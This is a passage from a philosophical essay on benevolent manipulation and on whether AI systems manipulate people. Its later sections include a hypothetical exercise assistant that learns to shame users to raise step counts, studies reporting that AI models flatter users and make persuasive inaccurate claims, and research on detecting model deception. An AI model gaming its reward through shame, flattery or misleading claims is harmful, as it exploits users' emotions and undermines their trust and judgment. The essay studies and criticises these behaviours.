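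Enoch doesn't think later approval settles the matter. He imagines that the Christian Scientist receives a transfusion while unconscious and is perfectly happy about it afterwards. This is possible if her religion forbids the treatment but doesn't regard having received it as a bad thing. He still thinks there was more wrong with treating her than with treating the patient who feared needles.

The problem is worse when the manipulation produced the gladness. The dean who had Beth brainwashed into working harder could point out that she now loves her work and thanks him for it. His defence would run like this:

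1. Changing Beth's values was permissible if she approves of it afterwards.
2. Her approval counts only if it is her own judgment, and not just another effect of what he did to her.
3. She approves because he changed her values.
4. So her approval counts only if changing her values was a legitimate way to shape her judgment.

But the dean was supposed to show that it was legitimate. If her approval were enough by itself, the dean would have a better defence the more thoroughly he had her brainwashed. Ronald Dworkin's requirement that endorsement be genuine is meant to rule out this defence. Philosophers have a related worry about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options. Enoch discusses this worry in a 2020 article, where he tries to explain both why consent matters and why it can be suspect.

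Later approval isn't always circular. A man whose friend tricked him into seeing a doctor wanted to live both before and after the trick. Because the trick didn't change the standard by which he judges it, his thanks are evidence that his friend served his wishes. Beth's thanks are mainly evidence that the brainwashing worked, since it changed the values by which she judges it.

Many cases fall between these. Suppose the matchmaker's couple have been married for twelve years and have a daughter. They can't easily wish that the matchmaker had left them alone, because then their daughter wouldn't exist. But this doesn't show that the matchmaker acted well. Parents are often glad to have a child they conceived through carelessness, but they don't conclude that being careless was sensible.

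It also matters what the person is glad about. Somebody who doesn't know about the manipulation can only be glad about the result. Stokke quotes Sissela Bok, who observes that people who find out about an important lie see that it kept them from choosing based on the best information. They can resent that and still be glad about the result.

### Acts that could be defended in public

Manipulators often hide what they are doing, so one way to judge whether an influence is acceptable is to consider what would happen if it were exposed. Thaler and Sunstein adopt a test of this kind from the philosopher John Rawls, which rules out any policy that officials would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. A stricter test is whether the influence would still work on people who knew about it.

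An influence can pass either test without anyone telling the target about it. Suppose a hospital holds a public meeting to defend a policy of letting nurses charm reluctant patients into taking their medicine, and the audience approves. A patient who later takes his pill because a nurse charmed him wasn't at the meeting, and even if he had been, he might not realise that she was charming him. Most of the people who approved the policy were healthy, so they were agreeing to something that would happen to others.

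The stricter test also concerns only what would happen if the target knew. If the patient would have taken his medicine even after the nurse explained what she was doing, she had little to lose by explaining it. She would need another reason for keeping quiet, such as not wanting to embarrass him.

Enoch imagines a cafeteria that tells customers about its nudges. A sign at the door welcomes them to "the nudging cafeteria" and explains that the salads are at eye level, the fries are just below and the plates are small. A customer who reads the sign and goes in has partly chosen the influence, and Enoch thinks she loses less autonomy than she would if the owner had kept quiet. He thinks she still loses some, but he suspects that many nudges people know about and agree to aren't even *pro tanto* wrong.

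Open influence can still be objectionable. In one of Stokke's examples, an employee needs his boss's permission to go outside and smoke. The boss thinks the employee would be better off without the cigarette, so he says there's no time, although both know there is plenty. The boss isn't trying to deceive the employee, but he still takes a choice away from him for his own good. The man who drank in front of his recovering colleague to win a promotion was also open about what he was doing.

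Innocent influence doesn't always have to be open, either. Suppose a woman's friends tell her they are taking her out for a quiet birthday dinner, but take her to a surprise party instead. Telling her first would have ruined the surprise, so the party fails the stricter test. Hardly anyone would object to it, and her enjoyment is only part of the reason. The deception lasts an afternoon, her friends always meant to reveal it, and it decides only how she spends one evening. She also knows that people throw surprise parties, and she has had years to say that she hates them. If she has said so, her friends shouldn't throw the party, though even then the wrong isn't very serious.

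The matchmaker is harder to excuse. Her deception has no natural end, and it affects a decision that people care about making themselves. In a draft he circulated with his paper on nudging, Enoch says he would happily let someone else manage his retirement savings, because all he wants is a good result. Choosing a romantic partner is different, because it matters who makes the choice. However, some matchmaking consists of seating two people next to each other at dinner, and they then have months to find out whether they like each other.

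We learn more by asking whether the matchmaker would tell the couple after their second date than by asking whether she would tell them eventually. Being willing to tell them eventually isn't enough, because she could wait until their wedding, when everybody is happy and it is too late for the truth to make much difference. If she only arranged the seats, she could probably tell them after the second date, and they would laugh about it. If she falsely told each of them that the other was already in love, she would have more reason to keep quiet, because they might start to wonder how much of their interest came from her.

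### How people react when they find out

These arguments rely on guesses about what people would accept, and experiments can test some of the guesses. In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) report seven studies with 2,260 participants. They define a paternalistic lie as one that is supposed to benefit the person who hears it, but that requires the liar to assume what would be good for her. They compare these lies with ones that clearly leave her better off.

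*A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018), a dissertation that reprints the article, describes the game used in five of the studies. Each participant believed that a partner had seen how a coin landed, but the partner was a computer. The partner said either "heads" or "tails", and the participant then chose one. A correct choice led to one prize and a wrong choice to another, and only the partner knew the prizes. The partner gained nothing either way. Afterwards, participants learned what the prizes were and that the coin had landed on heads, so those who had heard "tails" discovered that their partner had lied.

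The first study had 192 participants from a city in the northeastern United States. In the paternalistic version, the prizes were a 50 per cent chance of $1 and a 25 per cent chance of $2.25. People in a pilot study had found these about equally attractive, so a partner who lied had to assume which one the participant would want. In the other version, the lie got the participant two lottery tickets instead of one for the same gamble.

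Across the seven studies, people appreciated lies that clearly benefited them but reacted badly to paternalistic ones. They thought paternalistic liars didn't mean well, violated their autonomy and misjudged what they wanted. They disliked these lies even when they got the prize they preferred. This supports the distinction between being glad of a result and approving of how it came about. Liars who explained their good intentions repaired only some of the damage, so people can object to a lie even after hearing the case for it.

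The liars, on average, claimed the good intentions that people on the receiving end doubted. In a pilot study in which 148 real people played the partner, 44 chose to lie. Lupoli and colleagues asked these 44 how far they agreed that they had chosen the message they believed was best for the other player. Their average answer was 5.32 on a scale from 1 to 7, about 0.6 of a standard deviation above the midpoint. Some of them may have judged their own motives too kindly.

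Participants seem to have disliked a partner who lied to steer them to a particular gamble when the benefit was doubtful. The design suggests that they didn't simply resent having someone else decide for them, because a partner who told the truth steered them just as effectively.

Irving could fairly say that his case is different. The gambles were about equally attractive, so on average the lie didn't benefit the participants, who were dealing with strangers over a dollar or two. Two later studies used more realistic stories, but reactions to a story are a poor guide to how Tonya would react to a friend who kept her from serious injury. The partner in the game also couldn't ask which gamble the participant wanted, while Irving could have talked to Tonya.

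Related experiments suggest what Irving might lose if Tonya found out. Levine and Maurice Schweitzer found in *Prosocial Lies* that when someone lies to help another person, people become more willing to trust the liar's good will but less willing to trust his honesty. Tonya might still believe that Irving wants the best for her but stop believing what he tells her about her friends. His next warning would then be less useful to her, even if it was true.

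These studies don't show that the people in them were right to react as they did. Patients sometimes resent a doctor who tells them honestly that they drink too much. And people who feel no resentment may still have a complaint, as Beth does. The same caution applies to research on which nudges people accept. Fox and Tannenbaum's experiments suggest that a majority who accept a nudge may only be approving of its aim. The majority also can't waive the objections of people who reject the nudge.

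Such findings can still help check the factual claims that manipulators make in their own defence. Someone who says his target would have agreed is making a prediction, which evidence about how similar people react can support or weaken. Someone who says the influence would only have worked if he kept quiet about it is also making a factual claim. Enoch cites a 2018 paper by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues for the view that nudges can work even when people know about them. He also notes that the general effectiveness of nudges is controversial, citing a 2022 paper by Maier and colleagues that found no evidence for their effect after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. If a pension default works just as well when an employer explains it, she can't defend a letter that hides the explanation by saying that openness would have left her staff poorer.

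## Whether AI systems manipulate, and what experiments show about their influence

Irving, Carla and the matchmaker all intend to get somebody to do something. A computer program may steer people just as effectively without intending anything, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as manipulation.

Suppose an exercise assistant sends each user a message every evening and counts their steps the next day. Its company trains it to raise the count, so it tries many kinds of message and sends more of the ones that work. One user, Nora, has been told by her doctor to walk more, and she wants to. For a few weeks she gets facts about blood pressure and pictures of parks. But she walks furthest after a message that reads "Your daughter can probably tell you've given up", so the assistant sends her more like it, though nobody at the company wrote that message or thought of using shame.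 Before long she goes out every evening to get away from the feeling that she is a disgrace, and her blood pressure comes down.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a digital health assistant looks at what a user has bought and tells him he should be ashamed of ordering a meal. Klenk thinks designers need a good definition of manipulation to avoid it, because different definitions lead to different products. If manipulation is hidden influence, Nora's company could perhaps avoid it by telling her how the program picks its messages, but if open pressure can also be manipulation, the company would have to remove the shame from the messages.

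### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Some philosophers think manipulation requires very little intention. Marcia Baron thinks a reckless attempt to get one's way can be enough, and that the manipulator needn't be aware of what he is aiming at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them, though she doesn't consciously intend to. But Joan presumably has an unconscious motive, while the program may have no motives. If it has none, and manipulation requires at least an unconscious one, then the program doesn't manipulate Nora. This is hard to accept, because we would call it manipulation if her sister sent the same messages to get the same effect.

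Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and two colleagues consider dropping the requirement in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). Barnhill's definition mentions only what happens to the target's beliefs, desires and emotions, so a program could satisfy it. In one of their examples, Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement, mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief and a groundless fear, so it could also satisfy the definition, even though it doesn't manipulate her.

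They therefore suggest that a thing's behaviour is manipulative only if it also occurs partly because it tends to have that kind of influence on the target or on others like her. The mud would look the same if nobody minded cracks, whereas the program sends Nora its message because such messages shame people into walking. This explanation holds only if the shame causes the extra walking. The program records only steps, and if Nora walked further merely because the message arrived at six, when the rain usually stops, the shame would be a side effect. The company could test this by sending her a friendly message at six and a shaming one at eight.

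The condition is plausible, but it may include cases that people call manipulation only half seriously. A dog that got extra attention when it hurt its paw may keep limping after the paw has healed, because limping gets it attention. Its owners will say that it is manipulating them, though they may not mean this literally. Pepp and her colleagues allow that talk of manipulative machines might be similarly loose, as when we say that a crime scene "suggests" something. But they tentatively prefer to revise the concept of manipulation so that it doesn't require intention. Regulators could then identify systems that repeatedly influence people badly without having to work out what anyone intended. That is a good reason to use the word this way, even if it doesn't show that the word already has this meaning.

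Sven Nyholm, in the same collection, is more reluctant to call machines manipulators. He follows Baron in treating manipulativeness as a vice, and current machines aren't agents we can hold responsible for vices. He thinks they can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way, or belong to a team of humans and machines that manipulates. In Nora's case, the team would include the people who decided to reward step counts and who keep the product on sale, so she has somebody to complain to. But if nobody at the company has read the messages, the human members of the team have contributed only the aim of getting her to exercise, which she shares.

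### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that we should look at what manipulators fail to do instead of what they intend. Manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see her reasons. He gives two conditions, and someone who fails either of them is manipulating:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
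2. The method the influencer chooses does reveal reasons to her.

A method of influence reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support because she recognises those reasons. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a show of emotion.

The exercise program fails the first condition. One could confirm this by giving it messages that get people walking but say nothing relevant about exercise, and seeing whether it uses them. It also fails the second on most evenings when it shames Nora, because she thinks about what a failure she is instead of about her health.

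But the program fails the first condition even when it sends Nora an accurate fact about blood pressure, because it would have sent something irrelevant if that had worked better. So everything it sends counts as manipulative. Gorin reaches a similar verdict about the plotter who gives sound advice to win someone's trust. Klenk can accept this result, since he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong and mentions parents and lovers as people who may do it legitimately. Still, Nora has far more reason to object to the shaming than to the fact, and the first condition doesn't distinguish between them.

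The company could add a filter that removes any message that doesn't help users see a real reason to walk, and let the program choose among the rest. The program still wouldn't care about users, but the product would reflect its designers' care. This fits another view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, on which an algorithm is manipulative when its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. A company that rewards the program for users' steps and never reads the messages is plainly careless, since it could easily predict that shaming people sometimes works.

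The view has more difficulty with a company that does take care. Its staff might test the program for months and remove every insult they find. The program might still learn that Nora walks furthest after a reminder of how much her late husband enjoyed their walks, which makes her feel she has let him down. On this view, the program isn't manipulating her, although it feels much the same to Nora as before.

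Lawyers face a related problem when a rule about manipulation refers to intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that intentions can be attributed to an AI system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or the system's foreseeable effects. The choice matters a lot when the end is good. Nora's assistant looks innocent by the first three standards, since the aim in each case is more exercise, but not by the fourth, since its foreseeable effects include shame.

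Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the target instead. He holds that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it, even if whatever influenced her cannot have intentions. In his example, Iago turns out to be a cyborg, but Othello can still complain about how he came to believe that his wife was unfaithful. That seems right, but on this account we need to know whether the program treated Nora unjustly before we can say that it manipulated her. The definition therefore settles in advance whether manipulation is still wrong when it helps the target.

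Othello's complaint suggests that intention matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether the target has a complaint. As with the fundraiser and his donor, the influencer's own standard can't determine whether the target's complaint is justified, and a program may have no standard for how ashamed Nora should be. But by an objective standard, missing some walks doesn't make her a disgrace, so the program has made her feel shame that doesn't fit the facts. She can object to that even though nobody intended it, and the company is to blame to the extent that it could have prevented it.

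### An experiment on giving to charity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, one of them for a good cause. In that experiment, 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. 1,528 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, and 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The other 341 chatted with an AI system about something unrelated. The researchers told the model to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. A typical conversation lasted ten minutes.

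People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average than people who had the unrelated chat, and those who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more. The model raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points compared with the canvassers, and raised the amount that donors gave by 13 pence.

We can't tell from the size of the effect whether the model manipulated anybody. An honest fundraiser would offer facts about what a donation achieves. If the facts were true, and the donors ended up about as concerned as the children's situation warrants, then on the trickery account this was persuasion, unlike the case of the fundraiser who dwelt on a woman's coat until she felt far too guilty. But participants rated the model above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, including stirring their emotions and making them expect to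 regret not giving. That could be a sign of pressure. However, they also thought the model made stronger arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who feel convinced may give high marks for everything.

Klenk's account is less favourable. The researchers chose this strategy because an earlier study had found that it moved people to act, so the appeal seems to fail his first condition even if all its claims were true. However, a charity that tests two letters and sends the one that raises more money fails that condition in the same way.

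Participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. This might matter if manipulation is hidden influence, which is roughly how experts often define it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But as Klenk notes, such a view has to specify what is hidden from the target. If the target only has to be unaware of how the message was produced, then all undeclared AI text that influences people is manipulative, however good the reasons in it. That seems too strict. A donor might want to know that she is talking to a machine, but she wouldn't learn anything from that about what her money does for a child.

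### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues' other three experiments were about ten British political issues. AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had spent about eight hours researching the issues. The systems made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters coached by the researchers.

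Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far people's views moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People could hardly tell the difference, as the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

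These are mostly correlations, and the limits changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiments don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. They also don't show that more persuasive systems are less accurate. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. It is worrying that listeners rewarded accuracy so little. If a company trained a system only to persuade, even for an excellent cause, its audience's reactions would do little to keep it truthful.

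A model that makes a false claim may have no view about whether the claim is true, so it isn't necessarily lying. It is more like a waiter who tells a customer that the soup is vegan without checking. If recklessness is enough for manipulation, people who deploy such a system without checking its claims are manipulating its audience. This is much less clear on Noggle's account, since the people deploying the system may sincerely believe its claims.

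Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI systems' long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections, which would be a mild way of getting around their reasoning. But opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI systems' effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders' did. Five to ten months later, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

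Correcting a false belief seems a better end than winning an argument about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. If the system used true and relevant facts, this was honest persuasion on most of the accounts considered here, though Klenk would still ask why the system used them. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others in which AI convinced people to believe conspiracy theories. So changing someone's mind for the better doesn't show that they were responding to good evidence, and one has to check what the system told them.

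### Flattery and warmth

Nora's assistant learned to shame her because doing so raised its score. Real chatbots seem to learn flattery in a similar way. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models approved of what users had done 50 per cent more than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. Developers train models to match what users like, and users' positive feedback can make the flattery worse.

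The same paper describes two experiments on quarrels between people, with 1,604 participants in all. Flattering replies left participants more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. One experiment used imaginary situations, so its results may not reflect how people behave after a real quarrel.

On the trickery account, these replies are faulty when they make someone surer than she should be, but not when she was in the right. A valuable end is harder to find here than in the case of the teacher, whose flattery at least got her student into a class that did him good. A chatbot that tells a woman she was right to shout at her brother gives her a pleasant evening, but she may put off ringing him for another month.

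The company might try to solve Nora's problem by making the assistant kind. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) states a drawback of this in its title. One of its analyses, covering 439,960 observations, tests whether warmth training adds more errors when the user has stated a belief. If the finding carries over to exercise, a warm assistant would be more likely to agree with Nora when she says that a long walk will loosen up her swollen ankle. This could hurt her more than the shaming did, even though the assistant would not be steering her, since the walk was her own idea.

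### Whether a model deceives people for their own good

None of these experiments tested whether a model would mislead someone for that person's benefit, as Irving misled Tonya. It is difficult to show even that a model deceived anyone on its own initiative. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an attempt by Wu and colleagues, who gave models rules about who could contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another. The models' error rates differed depending on whether the chain of contacts was complete or missing a link. The researchers also compared the models' answers with their later answers to a simpler question, which the researchers took to reveal what the models really believed.

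*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* objects that the later answer shows only what a model favours when asked an easier question, not what it believed when it gave the earlier answer. To establish deception, one would have to show that the model favoured the false answer partly because it would mislead the listener, and that the aim of deceiving came from the model itself. A model's own explanation isn't enough, because it may not describe what produced the answer.

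Evidence of benevolent deception would also have to show that the model misled the person because this was good for her. Irving, for example, would drop his story if he learned that Tonya was safer at her partner's house than at home. Suppose Nora's assistant falsely tells her that her daughter has been asking about her walks. The company could give the assistant a medical report showing that Nora has a stress fracture and should rest. If it carries on as before, it was pursuing her step count and not her health. If it stops, that is some evidence that her health made a difference, though it may only have learned that the company doesn't want complaints from injured customers.

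### Lasting benefit

About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again how much they would donate. Neither the model nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. The money people had already given was worth just as much to the charity, but a fading effect would matter a great deal for paternalistic influence. A single walk does very little for Nora's blood pressure, so an assistant whose effect wears off by the summer has hardly helped her.

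A second donation also doesn't show whether the donor is glad she made the first one, or whether she would object if she learned how the model had persuaded her. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the effect may be different when more than £1 is at stake, such as when people decide whether to follow public-health policy. They also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on people's attitudes were unrelated to its effects on their behaviour. Nora could come to agree that she ought to walk more and still not do it.

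An experiment on benevolent manipulation would have to compare it with the best honest alternative. Researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant like Nora's or to one with the filter, which allows only accurate and relevant reasons. After a year, they could compare how far people walk, how many have injured themselves and how they feel about their bodies. They could then explain how each assistant had chosen its messages and ask people whether they would have agreed to it. If people with the filtered assistant walked nearly as far, the company would have very little justification for the shaming.

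## Whether benevolent manipulation is worse when an AI system does it

Nora's exercise assistant also sends its shaming messages to 400,000 other people. Many would call this worse than her sister sending Nora the same texts. They might mean that Nora has a stronger complaint because the shaming comes from a program. Or they might mean that her complaint is the same, but the company has 400,000 more people to answer to.

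The remedy depends on which of the two claims is true. If manipulation by a program is worse for each person than the same manipulation by a human, even a company with one customer has a reason not to use a program for it. If the only difference is that a program manipulates more often, it may do to Nora whatever her sister may do, and the company's special problem is its scale.

In the introduction to *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk argue that online manipulation warrants special concern because so much of people's lives now involves online technology, and because people often can't tell that something is manipulating them or who is behind it. In *Online manipulation* (2022), they describe four "aggravating factors": personalisation, opacity, users' absorption in what they are doing, and users' lack of control. They define an aggravating factor as one that makes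 manipulation more effective, more harmful, or harder to avoid or contest.

### The same message from a sister and a program

If Klenk is right that Othello's complaint depends on how Iago influenced him and not on what Iago is, then Nora has the same complaint whether a person or a program sent the message, as long as it works on her in the same way. Anyone who thinks the program's message is worse has to find a difference in how it influences her.

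In one respect, manipulation by the program is less bad than manipulation by a person. If the message about Nora's daughter came from her sister, Nora would learn what her sister thinks of her, and the two would have to keep seeing each other. The program presumably has no opinion of her. If manipulation is wrong because it is disrespectful, it is harder to find anyone who disrespects Nora here, at least until somebody at the company reads the messages and decides to keep them.

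Personalisation may count against the program, since it has learned which messages work on Nora. Jongepier and Klenk compare this to gaslighting, which succeeds because gaslighters know their victims' weaknesses. But Nora's sister has known her for sixty years and may know her weaknesses too. Jongepier and Klenk also warn that firms selling personalised influence boast about its power, while researchers find its effects hard to measure and sometimes doubtful. So personalisation makes the single message worse only if the program finds Nora's weaknesses better than her family could.

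Nora's lack of control over the assistant is a clearer difference. She can tell her sister to leave her daughter out of it, and her sister can apologise. With the assistant, she may have to choose between putting up with its messages and no longer using it. But this is a fault of the product, and the company could fix it by adding a button to turn those messages off.

### More people wronged

The simplest argument about scale runs like this:

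1. The company wrongs Nora when its assistant shames her into walking.
2. It wrongs 400,000 other people in the same way.
3. Wronging many people is worse than wronging one.
4. So the company does something worse than Nora's sister would.

This is a sound reason to care more about the company, but only because there are more acts. Scale also multiplies the benefits. Suppose the shaming does each person 1.5 units more good than honest messages would, and the wrong done to each person weighs 2 units. The net loss is 0.5 units for one person and 200,000 for 400,000 people. If the wrong weighed only 1 unit, both cases would be a net gain, so scale doesn't make a justified act unjustified.

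But the company's size does make it much harder for it to claim that it had no alternative. Irving had one evening to keep Tonya at home, while the company had months to look for honest messages that work, and a study costing £40,000 would come to 10 pence per user. It would be just as hard for a health ministry planning a poster campaign to make that claim.

Simple multiplication also leaves out some of the harm that comes with scale. Tonya will doubt Irving if she finds out about the lie, but if newspapers report that a popular assistant invents things for its users' good, even people it never misled may ignore its true warnings.

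### One idea of a good life

Another argument starts from the fact that sensible people disagree about how to live. Different people steer others in different directions, but a single AI system might steer everybody the same way. Valuable variety in how people live would then disappear, even if each person were slightly better off.

Imagine a town with three hundred meddling grandmothers. One schemes to get her grandson into the priesthood, another wants hers to go to sea, and a third wants hers to marry the baker's daughter. Now suppose an AI assistant quietly steers every young person in town toward a steady office job with a pension. Most of them do quite well, but the town runs out of fishermen, and the next generation grows up without seeing some of the lives it might have wanted.

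A system could avoid this by steering each person toward what they already value. This answers much of the objection, but the system would still use the same rule for everyone to work out what they value, such as whether to give more weight to what they say or to what they do. The objection is also weak where variety has no value, as when a system reduces the number of people with dangerously high blood pressure.

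Honest influence can also make people more alike. If an AI assistant gave everyone in a fishing town good arguments for office work, the town might still lose most of its fishermen. But a fisherman who is miserable in offices could see that the arguments didn't apply to him. If the assistant had flattered him into an office job instead, he would have had no argument to check against his own circumstances.

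### Power held by a few

A third argument concerns what else the company could do:

1. People who can manipulate many others into doing what is good for them can use the same means for other purposes.
2. It is bad for a few people to have this power over many, even if they never abuse it.
3. A company that runs a successful manipulative assistant has this power.
4. So there is something bad about running one, even if every user benefits.

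This is Raz's concern about subjecting one person's will to another's, applied to a whole population. One reply is that the power comes from having so many users, not from manipulating them, because a company that had only ever sent facts about blood pressure could start shaming people at any time.

That is partly right, but the manipulative company has a head start because it already has a record of what works on whom. Suppose a shoe manufacturer buys the company. The new owner learns that Nora responds to any mention of her daughter, and soon tells Nora that her daughter must be embarrassed by those old trainers. Jongepier and Klenk suggest judging such technology partly by the organisation's "moral compass", including its business model and how it responds to complaints. They add that this compass can change as a company grows.

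Another reply is that newspapers and schools also influence many people, and we regulate them instead of wishing they didn't exist. But a newspaper's critics can buy a copy and see what its readers see. The assistant's users all get different messages, so critics depend heavily on the company to find out what those messages are.

The argument about power is a good reason to worry about the arrangement, but it doesn't show that any particular message is worse, because Nora is just as exposed to a change of owner on evenings when the assistant sends her nothing.

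### Errors that coincide

Suppose a million people each get a push toward something meant to be good for them, and each person has a 5 per cent chance of being pushed toward the wrong thing. If a million separate friends and doctors do the pushing, and their mistakes are independent, they will mislead an average of 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000 people. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from the average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 218, so the actual number will almost certainly fall between 49,000 and 51,000.

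Now suppose one system pushes all million people, and any mistake comes from a single shared error, such as a wrong figure for how much exercise is safe. The system has a 5 per cent chance of misleading everyone and a 95 per cent chance of misleading nobody. The expected number of people misled is still 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000. But the chance of a disaster in which everyone is misled is now one in twenty, whereas with a million independent advisers it is practically zero.

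Each person still runs a 5 per cent risk, so Nora has no more reason to complain about being steered by the system than by a friend. Someone who cared only about the expected number of people misled would think the two situations equally bad.

But an injury can do more harm when many others happen at the same time. Suppose everyone who gets the wrong push tears a ligament, hospitals can treat 100,000 torn ligaments, and anyone they can't treat limps for life. The independent advisers injure about 50,000 people, who all get treatment. The system has a 5 per cent chance of leaving 900,000 people with a limp, so its expected number of lifelong injuries is 45,000, compared with roughly none for the advisers.

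The numbers depend on assumptions that defenders of AI systems can fairly question. Human advisers' mistakes aren't independent either. For years, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which turned out to increase the risk of cot death. People may also be divided among several AI systems. If ten systems each served 100,000 people and their errors were independent, the chance of misleading everyone would fall to about one in ten trillion, though there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one system misled all its users. Competing systems that learn from the same texts, or from each other, would do less to reduce the risk of misleading everyone.

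A shared error may also be easier to catch. Suppose the company first tries its system on 20,000 people and is certain to spot any error before going further. The expected number of people misled is then 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000, far fewer than the independent advisers mislead. If the company has only an even chance of spotting the error, the expected number is 0.05 × (0.5 × 20,000 + 0.5 × 1,000,000) = 25,500. That is still about half the advisers' figure, but there is a one in forty chance that everyone is misled. How well such a trial works depends on the good in question, because torn ligaments show up within weeks but someone may take twenty years to realise that he chose the wrong career.

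An honest system can also give a million people the same bad advice, but honest advice comes with reasons that each person can check. If three in ten people could see that the reasons didn't apply to them, the error would mislead 700,000 people instead of a million, and some of the other 300,000 would probably write in to complain. A message that works by shame gives people much less to check. It removes this safeguard when a mistake could mislead a million people, so the company has a reason to be honest that Irving, who had only one friend to mislead, didn't have.

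### Influence that is hard to see

The argument about opacity also concerns correction:

1. Bad influence often stops because somebody notices it and objects.
2. The influence of an AI system is hard to see.
3. So a system that is wrong about what is good for people may go on steering them for longer than a person would.
4. So benevolent manipulation is worse when an AI system does it.

"Hard to see" could mean that Nora doesn't notice the influence, that the company can't explain why the program chose a message, or that a pattern appears only when someone compares many conversations, and these have different effects.

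If Nora doesn't notice that the assistant is playing on her shame, the single act is worse, because she can't resist it. Jongepier and Klenk compare this to magic, where seeing how the trick works spoils it. But Irving's lie was just as hard for Tonya to notice, so manipulation by an AI system is worse in this respect only if it is harder to notice than manipulation by a person.

Benevolent manipulation may be worse when an AI system does it, because people forget that the system is steering them. Jongepier and Klenk point out that someone can know her watch is designed to steer her and still not have this in mind while she is trying to beat her running record. If asked, Nora would say that the assistant is steering her toward walking, but as she puts on her coat at six in the evening, she is thinking about her daughter.

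Jongepier and Klenk suggest that some people who need care, such as those with dementia, may benefit if a care robot is not entirely transparent to them. That is a reason to allow exceptions for people who can't use an explanation, but it doesn't justify withholding one from Nora.

Suppose Nora does notice and asks the company why the assistant mentioned her late husband. Its engineers reply that they know only that such messages get people walking. This is unsatisfying, but it doesn't seem to make the message itself worse. Her sister might not know why she brought him up either, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. The main problem is that the engineers can't easily prevent the next such message, because they can delete this one but don't know what the program will replace it with.

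Patterns across many conversations are harder still to correct. Suppose the assistant tends to mention absent loved ones to widowed users in the week of their wedding anniversary. Each user would think the timing was a coincidence. Nora could show the message to her daughter, and neither would find it odd. Somebody would have to compare thousands of conversations, along with the users' anniversaries, to see the pattern.

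The pattern is evidence that the messages exploit grief, but it isn't what makes them wrong. A message that exploited Nora's grief would wrong her even if nobody else received one. The pattern does change who can object, because the people with the complaint don't know they have one. Jongepier and Klenk remark that *Othello* has Emilia, who finally exposes Iago, but that there are few Emilias online. In this case, someone in Emilia's role would need access to the company's records.

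### What AI systems do better

Those records are also the best reply to the argument about opacity. The company can keep every message, test how the assistant treats a thousand imaginary widows, and change it for all its users overnight. Nobody can do the same with a country's well-meaning friends, or replay Irving's evening with Tonya to find out whether honesty would have worked.

But this shows only that the company could find and correct its mistakes if it looked for them, and it may prefer not to look while its users' step counts are rising. Letting independent researchers test the assistant would help if they could see enough of the records to find a pattern like the one about anniversaries.

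An AI system may also lack the selfish motives that make people unreliable judges of what is good for others, but it could still serve its company's interests at a user's expense. Irving might be in love with Tonya, and the grandmother who wants a priest in the family might be thinking about what the neighbours will say. A program presumably has no such motives, but the company wants people to keep paying for it, and that can affect how the company trains it. If the company rewarded the program for daily use instead of steps, the program might learn to keep Nora worried about her health.

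Perhaps the best point in favour of AI systems is that they may have better information about what helps. People usually know their own lives best, but a program with years of data from 400,000 people might predict better than Nora how much walking would lower her blood pressure, and even which plans she will give up by March.

This doesn't mean the program has better information about everything that matters. Nora knows she skipped her walk on Tuesday because her neighbour was crying on the stairs, while the program only has a record of the missed walk. Knowing what will get someone to act is also different from knowing whether they should.

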